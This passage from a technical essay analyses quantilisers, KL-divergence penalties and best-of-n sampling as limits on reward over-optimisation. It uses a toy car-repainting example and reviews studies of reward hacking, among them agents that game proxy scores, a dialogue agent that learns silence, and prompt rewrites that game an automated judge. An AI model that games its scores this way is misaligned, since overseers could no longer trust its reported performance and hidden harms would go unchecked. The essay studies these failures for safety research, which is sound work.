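| 0.01 | 0.973 | 101.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.871 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,010 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 1,000,000 | Certain | −999 |

The mean score keeps rising as q falls, but the true value peaks at q = 0.1. Setting q too low can be much worse than setting it too high. A value ten times too high produces a half-hearted paint job about half the time, while a value a hundred times too low gives a slightly worse result than leaving the car alone. At the lowest values of q, the loss is enormous.

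Armstrong also describes a case where the only way to get a high score is to do a lot of harm. No value of q helps there, and he attributes the failure to the score rather than to quantilising.

He considered another design, in which the agent chooses among all plans that score within some percentage of the best one. This reduces the problem of mediocre plans but makes it more likely that every remaining plan is harmful. In the pink-car case, the plans within 10% of the best score are B, C, D and E, and drawing from them in the reference's proportions is the same as setting q to 0.5. Within 1%, only D and E remain, which corresponds to a q of 0.001. So a small reduction in the margin raises the expected hidden cost from about 2 to about 1,000.

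He also suggests arranging the surroundings so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. For example, people could give an agent that has to make one paperclip, with its utility capped at one, equipment for melting and stretching steel and arms to operate it. If one safe plan scores well, many similar plans probably do too, and these would fill the top fraction. This relies on people correctly predicting that the safe plan will work, which seems reasonable for paperclips but would be much harder for a task they don't know how to do themselves.

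### Should the agent skip the very top as well?

If the highest-scoring plans are the suspicious ones, it seems odd to leave them in the draw. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question on LessWrong, proposes sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or always taking the action at the 99th percentile.

The first proposal works very well for the pink car. An agent that skips the top 1% and draws from the next 9% always hires the body shop. Its mean score falls by only 0.0003, and its expected hidden cost drops from 11.09 to 1. But this works because the harm is concentrated in the top-scoring plans. Spreading all the probability over 9% of the reference instead of 10% makes each plan in that range 11.1 times as likely instead of 10, so the worst case gets slightly worse while the score goes down. Skipping the top makes sense for designers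 who have reason to think the score gets less accurate as it rises, and one reply to the question makes much the same point.

Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is riskier than sampling at random from the top tenth. Suppose that plan C covers a hundred different body shops, each with a reference probability of 0.00099. A 0.1-quantiliser chooses at random, so it hires any particular shop with a probability of just under 1%. An agent that always takes the plan at one percentile hires the same shop every time, making that shop about 1,010 times as likely as under the reference. If that is the one shop that pours its solvents into the river, and the agent can't tell, the tenfold guarantee fails.

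The same reply questions whether designers need to prepare for the worst case at all. If they knew how the true values and the errors in the score were distributed, they could work out the best percentile and take the action at that percentile, without any randomness. But the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, which designers are unlikely to know well.

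A second reply is to accept the cut for jobs like stacking blocks, where an ordinary good plan is enough. Curing cancer is different because people want the AI to do something unlikely, so they can't also restrict it to likely things. The agent could do something new by taking many moderately good actions in a row, but a plan made of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not itself a 99th-percentile plan, so the simple guarantee no longer applies.

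### Hidden benefits

So far we have assumed that the score leaves out only harms, but it can also leave out benefits of ordinary plans. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Ryan Carey (2019) worked out what happens when both are possible.

Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part, which is the score the agent is given, and an implicit part, which covers everything else and can be positive or negative. The reference is a set of human demonstrations. He assumes only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations, reasoning that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still demonstrate it. The best strategy depends on how positive and how negative the implicit reward can be.

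| Limit on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilise, with a suitable q | Quantiliser's mean score + c − (c + k)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximise or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − c, or demonstrations' mean score − k |
| No limit | Imitate | Demonstrations' mean score − k |

The case with an upper limit follows from Taylor's argument. Each plan's shortfall below c can be treated as its hidden cost. This cost is never negative and averages at most c + k over the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q for the quantiliser. If c is zero, there are no hidden benefits and the bound reduces to Taylor's original guarantee.

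Hidden benefits make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that nine demonstrations in ten have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But if the harmful tenth is also the top-scoring tenth, a 0.1-quantiliser does 9 units of harm every time, without the benefits that offset it in the demonstrations. MIRI's summary mentions a problem of this kind, noting that quantilisers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

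When the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, quantilising is never the best choice. An adversary can put large hidden benefits on the plans the quantiliser avoids, which keeps the demonstrations' average up, and put the greatest allowed harm on all the plans it takes. With the pink-car scores, k = 0.001 and a maximum hidden harm of 0.02, a maximiser is guaranteed 0.980, a 0.1-quantiliser 0.950 and an imitator 0.556. If the maximum harm is 1,000 instead, the imitator is still guaranteed 0.556, but the other two are guaranteed only about −999. Carey's proof shows that no strategy, including a mixture, can beat the better of the maximiser and the imitator. The theorem as printed puts every strategy's guarantee below those of both the maximiser and the imitator, which can't be right, because each of them attains its own.

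If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation is safe. Any other strategy takes some plan more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The adversary can put a huge harm on the first and a balancing benefit on the second, making the expected loss arbitrarily large. Carey points out that strategies which add a score for success to a score for resembling the demonstrations have trouble even without hidden benefits, because they tend to settle on a single action, and any single action in a continuum has a reference probability of zero.

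It's debatable which case fits a powerful AI. An agent repainting a car probably can't do much unrecorded good, so an upper limit near zero on that good seems about right. But an agent that runs a hospital or a government could do a great deal of unrecorded good and harm.

### Three games with misleading scores

Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games he had altered so that the agent's score differed from the true reward. To build a quantiliser, he ranked human games by the score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. He compared the quantilisers with an imitator trained on all the human games and with a reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error to maximise the score.

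In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finishing line. At each step the true reward falls by one, but the agent was scored on how far to the right the car was. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the line. Carey played 901 games of this task by hand and recorded them.

In Hopper, a simulated robot has to hop forwards without falling. Carey and a student volunteer played 3,835 games in about four hours. The agent's score was how far the robot leaned forward at the ankle. Carey had some reason to choose this, since leaning forward went with better performance in the human games. The optimiser made the robot lean forward, and it fell over.

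In Video Pinball, players can trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores points indefinitely. The agent's score was the ordinary game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for time spent using this trick. The optimiser used the trick. Carey took 380 human games from an existing dataset.

Every optimiser got a high score but a low true reward, and the quantilisers did better than the optimisers in all three games. But they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made no substantial difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's paper is inconsistent about which values of q he tried. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes the value that clearly succeeded, while the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

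The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only game in which the implicit reward can't be positive, so it's the only one where quantilising has a guarantee, yet the quantilisers did best in Hopper. Carey suggests that errors arose because the agents learned from a sample of human play rather than the full reference distribution, and because a network trained to copy the best games only approximates a true quantiliser. Small samples may have made these errors worse. The top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

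Carey designed the scores to be easy to exploit, so the optimisers were fairly easy to beat. Plain imitation did at least as well as quantilising in two of the three games. The experiments show that copying high-scoring human games can avoid an exploit that a direct search finds, but they give much weaker evidence that quantilising is worth using instead of imitation.

Carey also mentions a 2017 planning method by Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch that amounts to quantilising, although they arrived at it independently. Their agent plans inside a learned model of the world and scores each plan by the performance the model predicts. A plan can score too highly because the model is wrong, even if the designers have described the goal perfectly.

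### Drawing a few plans and keeping the best

An agent that can't list every plan can still approximate a quantiliser by drawing a sample of plans from the reference, scoring them, and picking at random from the best fraction. The simplest version, which engineers call best-of-n sampling, draws n plans and takes the one with the highest score.

Best-of-ten sampling also makes no plan more than ten times as likely, because the agent can only choose a plan it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan in ten tries is at most ten times its reference probability. But in the pink-car case, about 35% of batches of ten happen to contain nothing better than painting by hand. The mean score is therefore 0.945, compared with 0.970 for the exact 0.1-quantiliser, while the expected hidden cost is almost the same, at 10.74. Sampling also takes more computation as q shrinks, because an agent has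 to score millions of plans to find the best one in a million.

Recent experiments have focused on related methods like this one rather than on quantilisers themselves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models that generate several answers and use an imperfect score to choose among them. For the selection methods it covers, as selection gets stronger, true quality either improves throughout, improves and then declines, declines and then improves, or declines throughout. The paper calls the point where improvement turns into decline the hacking threshold, and proposes hedging, which means balancing the score against staying close to the reference. One of its methods, best-of-Poisson, randomises the number of candidates.

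*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar form of hedging on models that control robots from images and written instructions. The system chose at random from 75 candidate actions, giving higher-scoring candidates more probability. A setting called β controlled how strongly it favoured them. Unlike a quantiliser, the method has no sharp cutoff, so it sometimes picks a low-scoring candidate. The better settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without steering. Very soft selection, with β at 0.5, lost most of that gain, while very sharp selection favoured candidates whose scores were overestimated. This is much the same trade-off as in Armstrong's pictures. No single β was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every kind of scoring error, and the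 paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that quantilisers will be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and so reduce performance too much. This objection does not seem to hold for the pink car, where a 0.1-quantiliser gives up only 0.03 of the maximiser's score because good body shops are common. It is stronger when good plans are rare. If people trying to cure a disease would find a working treatment once in a billion attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser would find one at most once in 100 million, because the cap on p applies to good plans as well as bad ones. A much smaller q would raise that limit, but it would also raise the limit on hidden harm.

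## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Developers who train language models often use a softer limit than the quantiliser's cap. The agent may give a plan any probability, but it receives a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from the reference distribution, which developers usually call the base policy. The standard penalty is the KL divergence.

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy objective. Developers then train the language model to score highly while staying close to how it behaved before this training.

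### How the penalty changes the reference

Write r for the reference's probabilities and p for the agent's. The agent chooses p to maximise

mean score under p − β × KL(p, r)

where β is the amount of score the agent would give up to avoid one nat of divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution:

p*(plan) = r(plan) × exp(score(plan)/β) / Z

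Z is the sum of r × exp(score/β) over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives score = β ln(p*/r) + β ln Z for every plan. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The agent cannot affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only optimum.

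Raising a plan's score by β multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. A large β keeps the agent near the reference, and as β approaches zero the agent becomes a maximiser. An agent with a fixed limit on KL instead of a penalty follows the same formula, with β set so that the agent reaches the limit.

In the pink-car table with β = 0.01, the KL-penalised agent hires the body shop with probability 0.842, repaints the car and locks it away with probability 0.154, and seizes resources with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is 2.57 nats and its mean hidden cost is about 173, compared with 2.30 nats and 11.09 for the 0.1-quantiliser. The next table compares KL-penalised agents with quantilisers that have exactly the same KL divergence.

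| β | KL in nats | Mean score | Chance of plan E | Mean hidden cost | Quantiliser's mean score | Quantiliser's hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.923 | 4.5 in a million | 4.9 | 0.915 | 2.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.951 | 19 in a million | 20 | 0.927 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.57 | 0.974 | 171 in a million | 173 | 0.970 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 2,687 in a million | 2,697 | 0.999 | 1,011 |

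No other agent gets a higher mean score for the same KL, so the KL-penalised agent has the higher mean score in every row, though only very slightly in the last. But its hidden cost is between two and twelve times the quantiliser's. KL divergence is an average over what the agent does, so a plan that the agent rarely takes adds almost nothing to it. With β = 0.01, plan E is 171 times as likely as under the reference. This adds less than a thousandth of a nat to the KL divergence, but plan E accounts for nearly 99% of the hidden cost.

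If each unit of hidden cost again cancels a thousandth of a pink car, a β of about 0.03 gives the highest true value, 0.931. The 0.1-quantiliser gets 0.959.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has no explicit penalty, but n limits how far it can go. For years, papers gave its KL divergence as exactly

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is correct when no two draws ever coincide. If we rank all possible answers by score, each has a percentile u between 0 and 1. Under the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed. The highest of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

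Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Taking more samples makes the better output almost certain, but the KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the better output's probability can at most double. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats. The formula is accurate when every output is very unlikely, as with long passages of text. It is less accurate for the five pink-car plans, where best-of-ten sampling has a KL of 1.17 nats and the formula gives 1.40.

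Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, even a large n uses little KL. Ten nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples per answer. As the previous section showed, best-of-n also never makes a plan more than n times as likely. This is a much stronger restriction than the KL figure alone.

### What three limits guarantee about hidden cost

How much hidden harm an agent could cause while staying within a set distance of a trusted policy depends on how that distance is measured.

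A cap of 1/q on the probability ratio p/r gives the quantiliser's guarantee, which needs only a finite mean cost under the reference.

The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (p − r)²/r over all plans, so it penalises large ratios much more than KL does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

mean cost under p ≤ mean cost under r + √(chi-squared × variance of cost under r)

This is useful only if the variance is finite, which is a stronger requirement.

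For KL, the corresponding result is an entropy inequality, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their proofs. For any t greater than zero,

mean cost under p ≤ [KL + ln(mean of exp(t × cost) under r)] / t

This requires a finite exponential moment: exp(t × cost) must have a finite mean for some positive t. Very bad outcomes must therefore become exponentially rarer as they get worse.

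This works well when costs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The bound on the increase in mean cost is KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 × KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 × KL). So a KL divergence of ten nats can raise the mean cost by at most 4.5 standard deviations.

The pink-car costs are very different. With only five plans, every average is finite, but the mean of exp(cost) under the reference has more than 400,000 digits. The mean cost is only 1.109, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

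The 0.1-quantiliser has a largest ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. We can set each of these values as the limit for a different agent and compare what the three agents could do.

| Limit | Highest-scoring agent: mean score | Highest-scoring agent: hidden cost | Largest hidden cost the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 10 | 0.9703 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
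| Chi-squared at most 9 | 0.9704 | 15.3 | 3,001 |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 0.9713 | 92 | 203,000 |

The last column shows what could happen if the agent used its whole allowance on the most harmful plan. Under the KL limit, it could take plan E 20% of the time. The highest-scoring agent does far less harm because E scores only slightly better than the body shop, so it has little reason to use its allowance on E. If E's score were a thousand times higher, the agent would take E much closer to 20% of the time.

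The difference grows as the harmful event becomes rarer. If the event has a reference probability of one in a billion, an agent with ten nats of KL can raise its probability to about 0.52. A quantiliser with the same KL (q = e⁻¹⁰) can raise it to at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and an agent with the same chi-squared divergence as that quantiliser can raise it to about 0.005. Raising an event's probability from ε to a takes roughly a × ln(a/ε) nats of KL, so reaching a for an event a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9a more nats.

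Total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has moved from some plans to others, is worse still. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent maximising its score within a limit on this distance increases the probability of optimal actions only. For the pink car, an agent allowed to move 0.1 of its probability would move all of it from the half-hearted attempt to plan E. Its mean score would be only 0.637, with a hidden cost of about 100,000. KL at least gives an infinite penalty to any action the reference never takes.

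A designer who can put an upper limit on the harm can also use a bound from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). The paper uses a standard inequality to show that if the error in the score varies by at most M, the average error can change by no more than M√(KL/2). This can be useful when the worst possible harm is small. But in the pink-car case M is about a million, so the bound for 2.30 nats is 1.07 million, which is more than the harm from choosing plan E every time.

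### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from its base policy. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold-standard model.

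The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about six nats, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

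Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores remained more reliable under optimisation. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

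In the experiments, changing the KL penalty affected how far the model moved along the curve, but not its gold score at any given KL. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments with no KL penalty.

They also found that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. KL also counts changes unrelated to the score, while a small, well-chosen change can have a large effect. A limit of ten nats could therefore be strict for one training method and lax for another.

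Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because it makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts but doesn't reverse them.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the proxy on them. If a and b stayed the same in each round, splitting the total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score. This gain is calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment, and it can't keep growing with k, because the formula must break down when the rounds get short enough.

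*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

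### How much KL the data can support

If more comparisons make a better proxy, the KL allowance should presumably grow with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues worked out how fast, using a model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, and the agent learns about them only from M comparisons. They prove that the gain over the base policy is at most σ√(2 × KL), by the argument given above for normal costs, and also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL or of ln M, whichever is smaller.

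The KL allowance should therefore grow with ln M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more nats, and any KL beyond that mostly increases the risk of over-optimisation.

They tested the prediction with a gold standard of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they used 128 new prompts to find the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M.

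It is less clear whether the square root belongs there. A linear fit in ln M had an R² of 0.990, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted the larger proxies better. Either way, the peak gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

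This might reassure designers, because it gives them a rule for setting the allowance. But both the theory and the gold standard assume fairly well-behaved values. In the theory, an answer's value is normally distributed, so nothing like plan E can occur.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied scores that equal true value plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of the error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. An agent can then have an arbitrarily high mean score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while its true value may be no higher than the base policy's.

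The agent does this by very occasionally choosing plans with extremely high errors. Suppose that under the reference, an error exceeds x with probability 1/x². An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². If the agent raises this to 10⁻⁴, its mean score goes up by at least 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.0017 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above a billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the mean score still goes up by at least 100, but the divergence is only 0.0000024 nats. A stricter KL limit just pushes the agent towards rarer and more extreme errors.

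If an error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ instead, the same trick at x = 1,000,000 requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats. For light-tailed errors like this, Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence keeps the increase in the mean score small. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

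The word "catastrophic" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the agent ends up no better than the base policy. Harm requires a further condition, such as high errors and hidden costs tending to occur together.

Quantilisers have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that draws plans from the reference but keeps only those scoring above some cutoff, as a quantiliser does. If the score's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the cutoff eventually brings the expected true value back to the reference's average. The cap on probability ratios still limits the harm, but it doesn't prevent this loss of benefit.

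Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores from real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a language model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for strings that would score as high as possible on the larger model. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model and raise the mean score by only about 0.02.

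So these reward models left little room for the trick. This is reassuring for chatbots scored by similar models, but less so for agents scored on money, clicks or anything else that occasionally takes enormous values. A designer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the score. But the pink-car score is already capped, and the KL-penalised agent still does a lot of hidden harm, because the cap doesn't limit the harm.

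### What ten nats can buy

Cohen and colleagues tested a KL limit on a conversation between a teacher and a student. The trained agent wrote the teacher's lines, and an unmodified language model, Mixtral, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as judged by another model. The reference was Mixtral itself. (How far anyone can trust a reference that only imitates people is a separate question.)

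A fixed KL penalty proved hard to set. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed the agent with a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a silent teacher got many empty replies. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added very little KL. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better about 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85% against the 10-nat agent.

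The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. A silent teacher isn't dangerous, and the reward was poor. But the agent's behaviour changed completely within a seemingly modest allowance. Ten nats over 256 tokens (words or parts of words) averages only 0.04 nats per token, so a low figure per token doesn't guarantee that the behaviour as a whole has stayed similar.

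### Distance and error are different things

A KL limit helps when the score becomes less accurate as the agent moves away from the reference. Wahi gives a small example where it doesn't help. There are three outputs, each with a reference probability of 1/3 and a true reward of zero, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second a reward of 1. One agent moves 0.28 nats from the reference and takes the second output 15% of the time. Another exploits the error more, taking that output 40% of the time, even though it moves only 0.013 nats.

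A proxy can also overrate the reference's most common behaviour. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference gives a worthless output half the time, and a faulty proxy rates that output above all others. Both a KL-penalised agent and best-of-n sampling get steadily worse as they optimise harder, without the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. An agent that always gives the worthless output has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference, so any KL limit loose enough to be useful would allow it.

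Wahi extends the comparison to systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts, the standing instructions for a language model. In one commercial system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations approved by an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new version used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Developers can limit how many words such a revision changes, but this does not limit KL, since one short instruction can change every answer and a long addition may change almost none.

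Limits also don't add up when developers combine methods. If they rewrite a prompt and then apply best-of-n sampling, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n bounds the distance from the model with the new prompt, but not from the original model. KL has no triangle inequality (the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour), so two small divergences in a row can amount to a very large one.

### Alternatives to the plain KL penalty

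We can instead penalise the chi-squared divergence. The best p/r is then zero below some threshold score and rises linearly above it, whereas under KL it rises exponentially with the score. In the pink-car comparison above, switching from KL to chi-squared reduced the hidden cost from 92 to 15.3 and lowered the mean score by less than 0.001. The worst case of 3,001 is still far above the quantiliser's, so chi-squared is a compromise between KL and the quantiliser.

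Another option is to keep the KL penalty but replace each score with its percentile under the reference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes this assumption for mathematical convenience, but it also helps safety. If percentiles run from 0 to 1 and λ = 1/β, the KL-penalised agent can't make any plan more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as it is under the reference. With λ = 10, this limit is just over 10, about the same as for a 0.1-quantiliser. A plan that beats all the others by a huge margin gets no more weight than one that beats them slightly, so the agent has no reason to seek extreme scores.

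The same paper's best-of-Poisson method closely approximates this agent by sampling. It draws one plan plus a random number of others, averaging μ, and keeps the best. For the same mean percentile, its KL divergence from the trusted policy is at most 0.007 nats above that of the KL-penalised optimum, and it makes no plan more than μ + 1 times as likely as the trusted policy does. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the point where further selection starts to hurt, but the algorithm requires a sample of answers whose true rewards are known. Collecting one is feasible for the quality of ordinary answers, but much less so for a harm as rare as plan E.

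A pessimistic agent instead marks down scores that it has little evidence for. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent trained on the best estimate of people's preferences could fail, while one trained on a cautious estimate succeeded, provided the comparisons covered enough of the relevant answers. Combining several reward models can help in a similar way, because the agent can avoid answers that the models score differently. But Wahi points out that the models may share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers. Neither approach would steer the agent away from plan E, because its score is accurate.

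### The penalty in current training

It is hard to tell how much today's language models depend on a KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that all leading models were trained with one. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described a limit on divergence from a reference as the consensus recipe for preventing over-optimisation. These are general remarks in papers about other questions, not surveys of what developers do.

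Kwa and colleagues give the best reason, a theoretical one, to doubt that the penalty alone explains why current models behave reasonably well. They argue that a KL penalty gives no protection if the errors have heavy tails. Light-tailed errors must therefore be part of the explanation, and stopping early may be too.

Training without the penalty is still somewhat restricted. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which discourages the model from moving far from a recent version of itself at each update. This slowed its drift from the original model and, for reasons they could not explain, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. But each update starts where the last one ended, so limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

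## Plans made of many decisions

The pink-car agent chose once, among five complete plans. Most jobs take a series of decisions, and limiting each decision separately does not limit the whole plan to the same degree. Suppose a job takes ten independent decisions, and at each one the reference distribution gives the top-scoring option a probability of 0.1. An agent that quantilises each decision at q = 0.1 takes the top option every time. Each choice is ten times as likely as under the reference, but the whole sequence is 10¹⁰ times as likely, because the reference would produce it only once in 10¹⁰ attempts. The expected hidden harm from that sequence can grow by the same factor.

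KL divergence also accumulates, at 2.30 nats per decision, or 23 nats over the ten decisions. To keep the whole sequence within a tenfold limit, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 at each of ten decisions, or 0.98 at each of a hundred, and would then do little more than imitate the reference.

### Choosing separately or together

Taylor illustrated the problem with two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The reference picks both numbers uniformly at random, so its pairs are spread evenly over the unit square. The agent quantilises at q = 0.125.

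If it treats the games separately, it draws each number from the range 0.875 to 1, so the pair falls in a corner that covers 1/64 of the square. If it treats them as one decision, it ranks pairs by their sum and draws from the top eighth, a triangle where the two numbers add up to at least 1.5. If all the hidden harm lies in the corner, separate choices raise the expected harm 64-fold, while the joint choice raises it only 8-fold.

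The separate choices also score better, with an average total of 1.875 against 1.667, because they apply six bits of optimisation pressure instead of three. When the pressure is equal, the scores are nearly the same. An agent that uses q = 0.354 in each game has the same eightfold worst case as the joint chooser and an average total of 1.646. Designers can therefore limit each decision separately, provided they keep track of the total pressure across all decisions.

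However, a fixed total allows very little optimisation on a long job. Over a hundred such games, an agent that quantilises the whole sequence at q = 0.1 averages about 0.55 per game, barely above the reference's 0.50, while an agent that quantilises each game at q = 0.1 averages 0.95.

Taylor pointed out that the second agent is safe if the total hidden harm is the sum of the harms that each decision does by itself. Each of these harms then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total, however many decisions there are.

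### A million harmless trades

Taylor also gave a case where this assumption fails badly. A trading AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the reference is a fair coin toss for each trade. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1. After a million trades, or nearly two years, it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to encode a hostile AI, the computer starts that AI.

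An agent that deliberately made those trades would at most double the probability of each one, from 1/2 to 1. But it would produce that file every time, while the coin would produce it about once in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ attempts. If the harms of separate trades simply added up, the agent would do at most twice as much harm as the coin, but that limit can fail when the harm depends on the whole file.

Taylor doesn't claim that quantilising each trade would lead to this. A quantiliser would choose each trade for its score, so the trades would spell out the program only by accident. She thinks quantilising trades separately is usually safe, and asks for an assumption about harm that would permit it while ruling out the malicious trader. Adding up the harms of single trades wouldn't rule out that trader, because no single trade is harmful.

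A limit on the whole sequence does rule out the malicious trader. A 0.1-quantiliser that ranks complete sequences can make the fatal one at most ten times as likely, so it would still practically never occur. A limit of ten nats on the sequence is much weaker and would allow the fatal file about once in 69,000 attempts.

### Capping the time spent in each state

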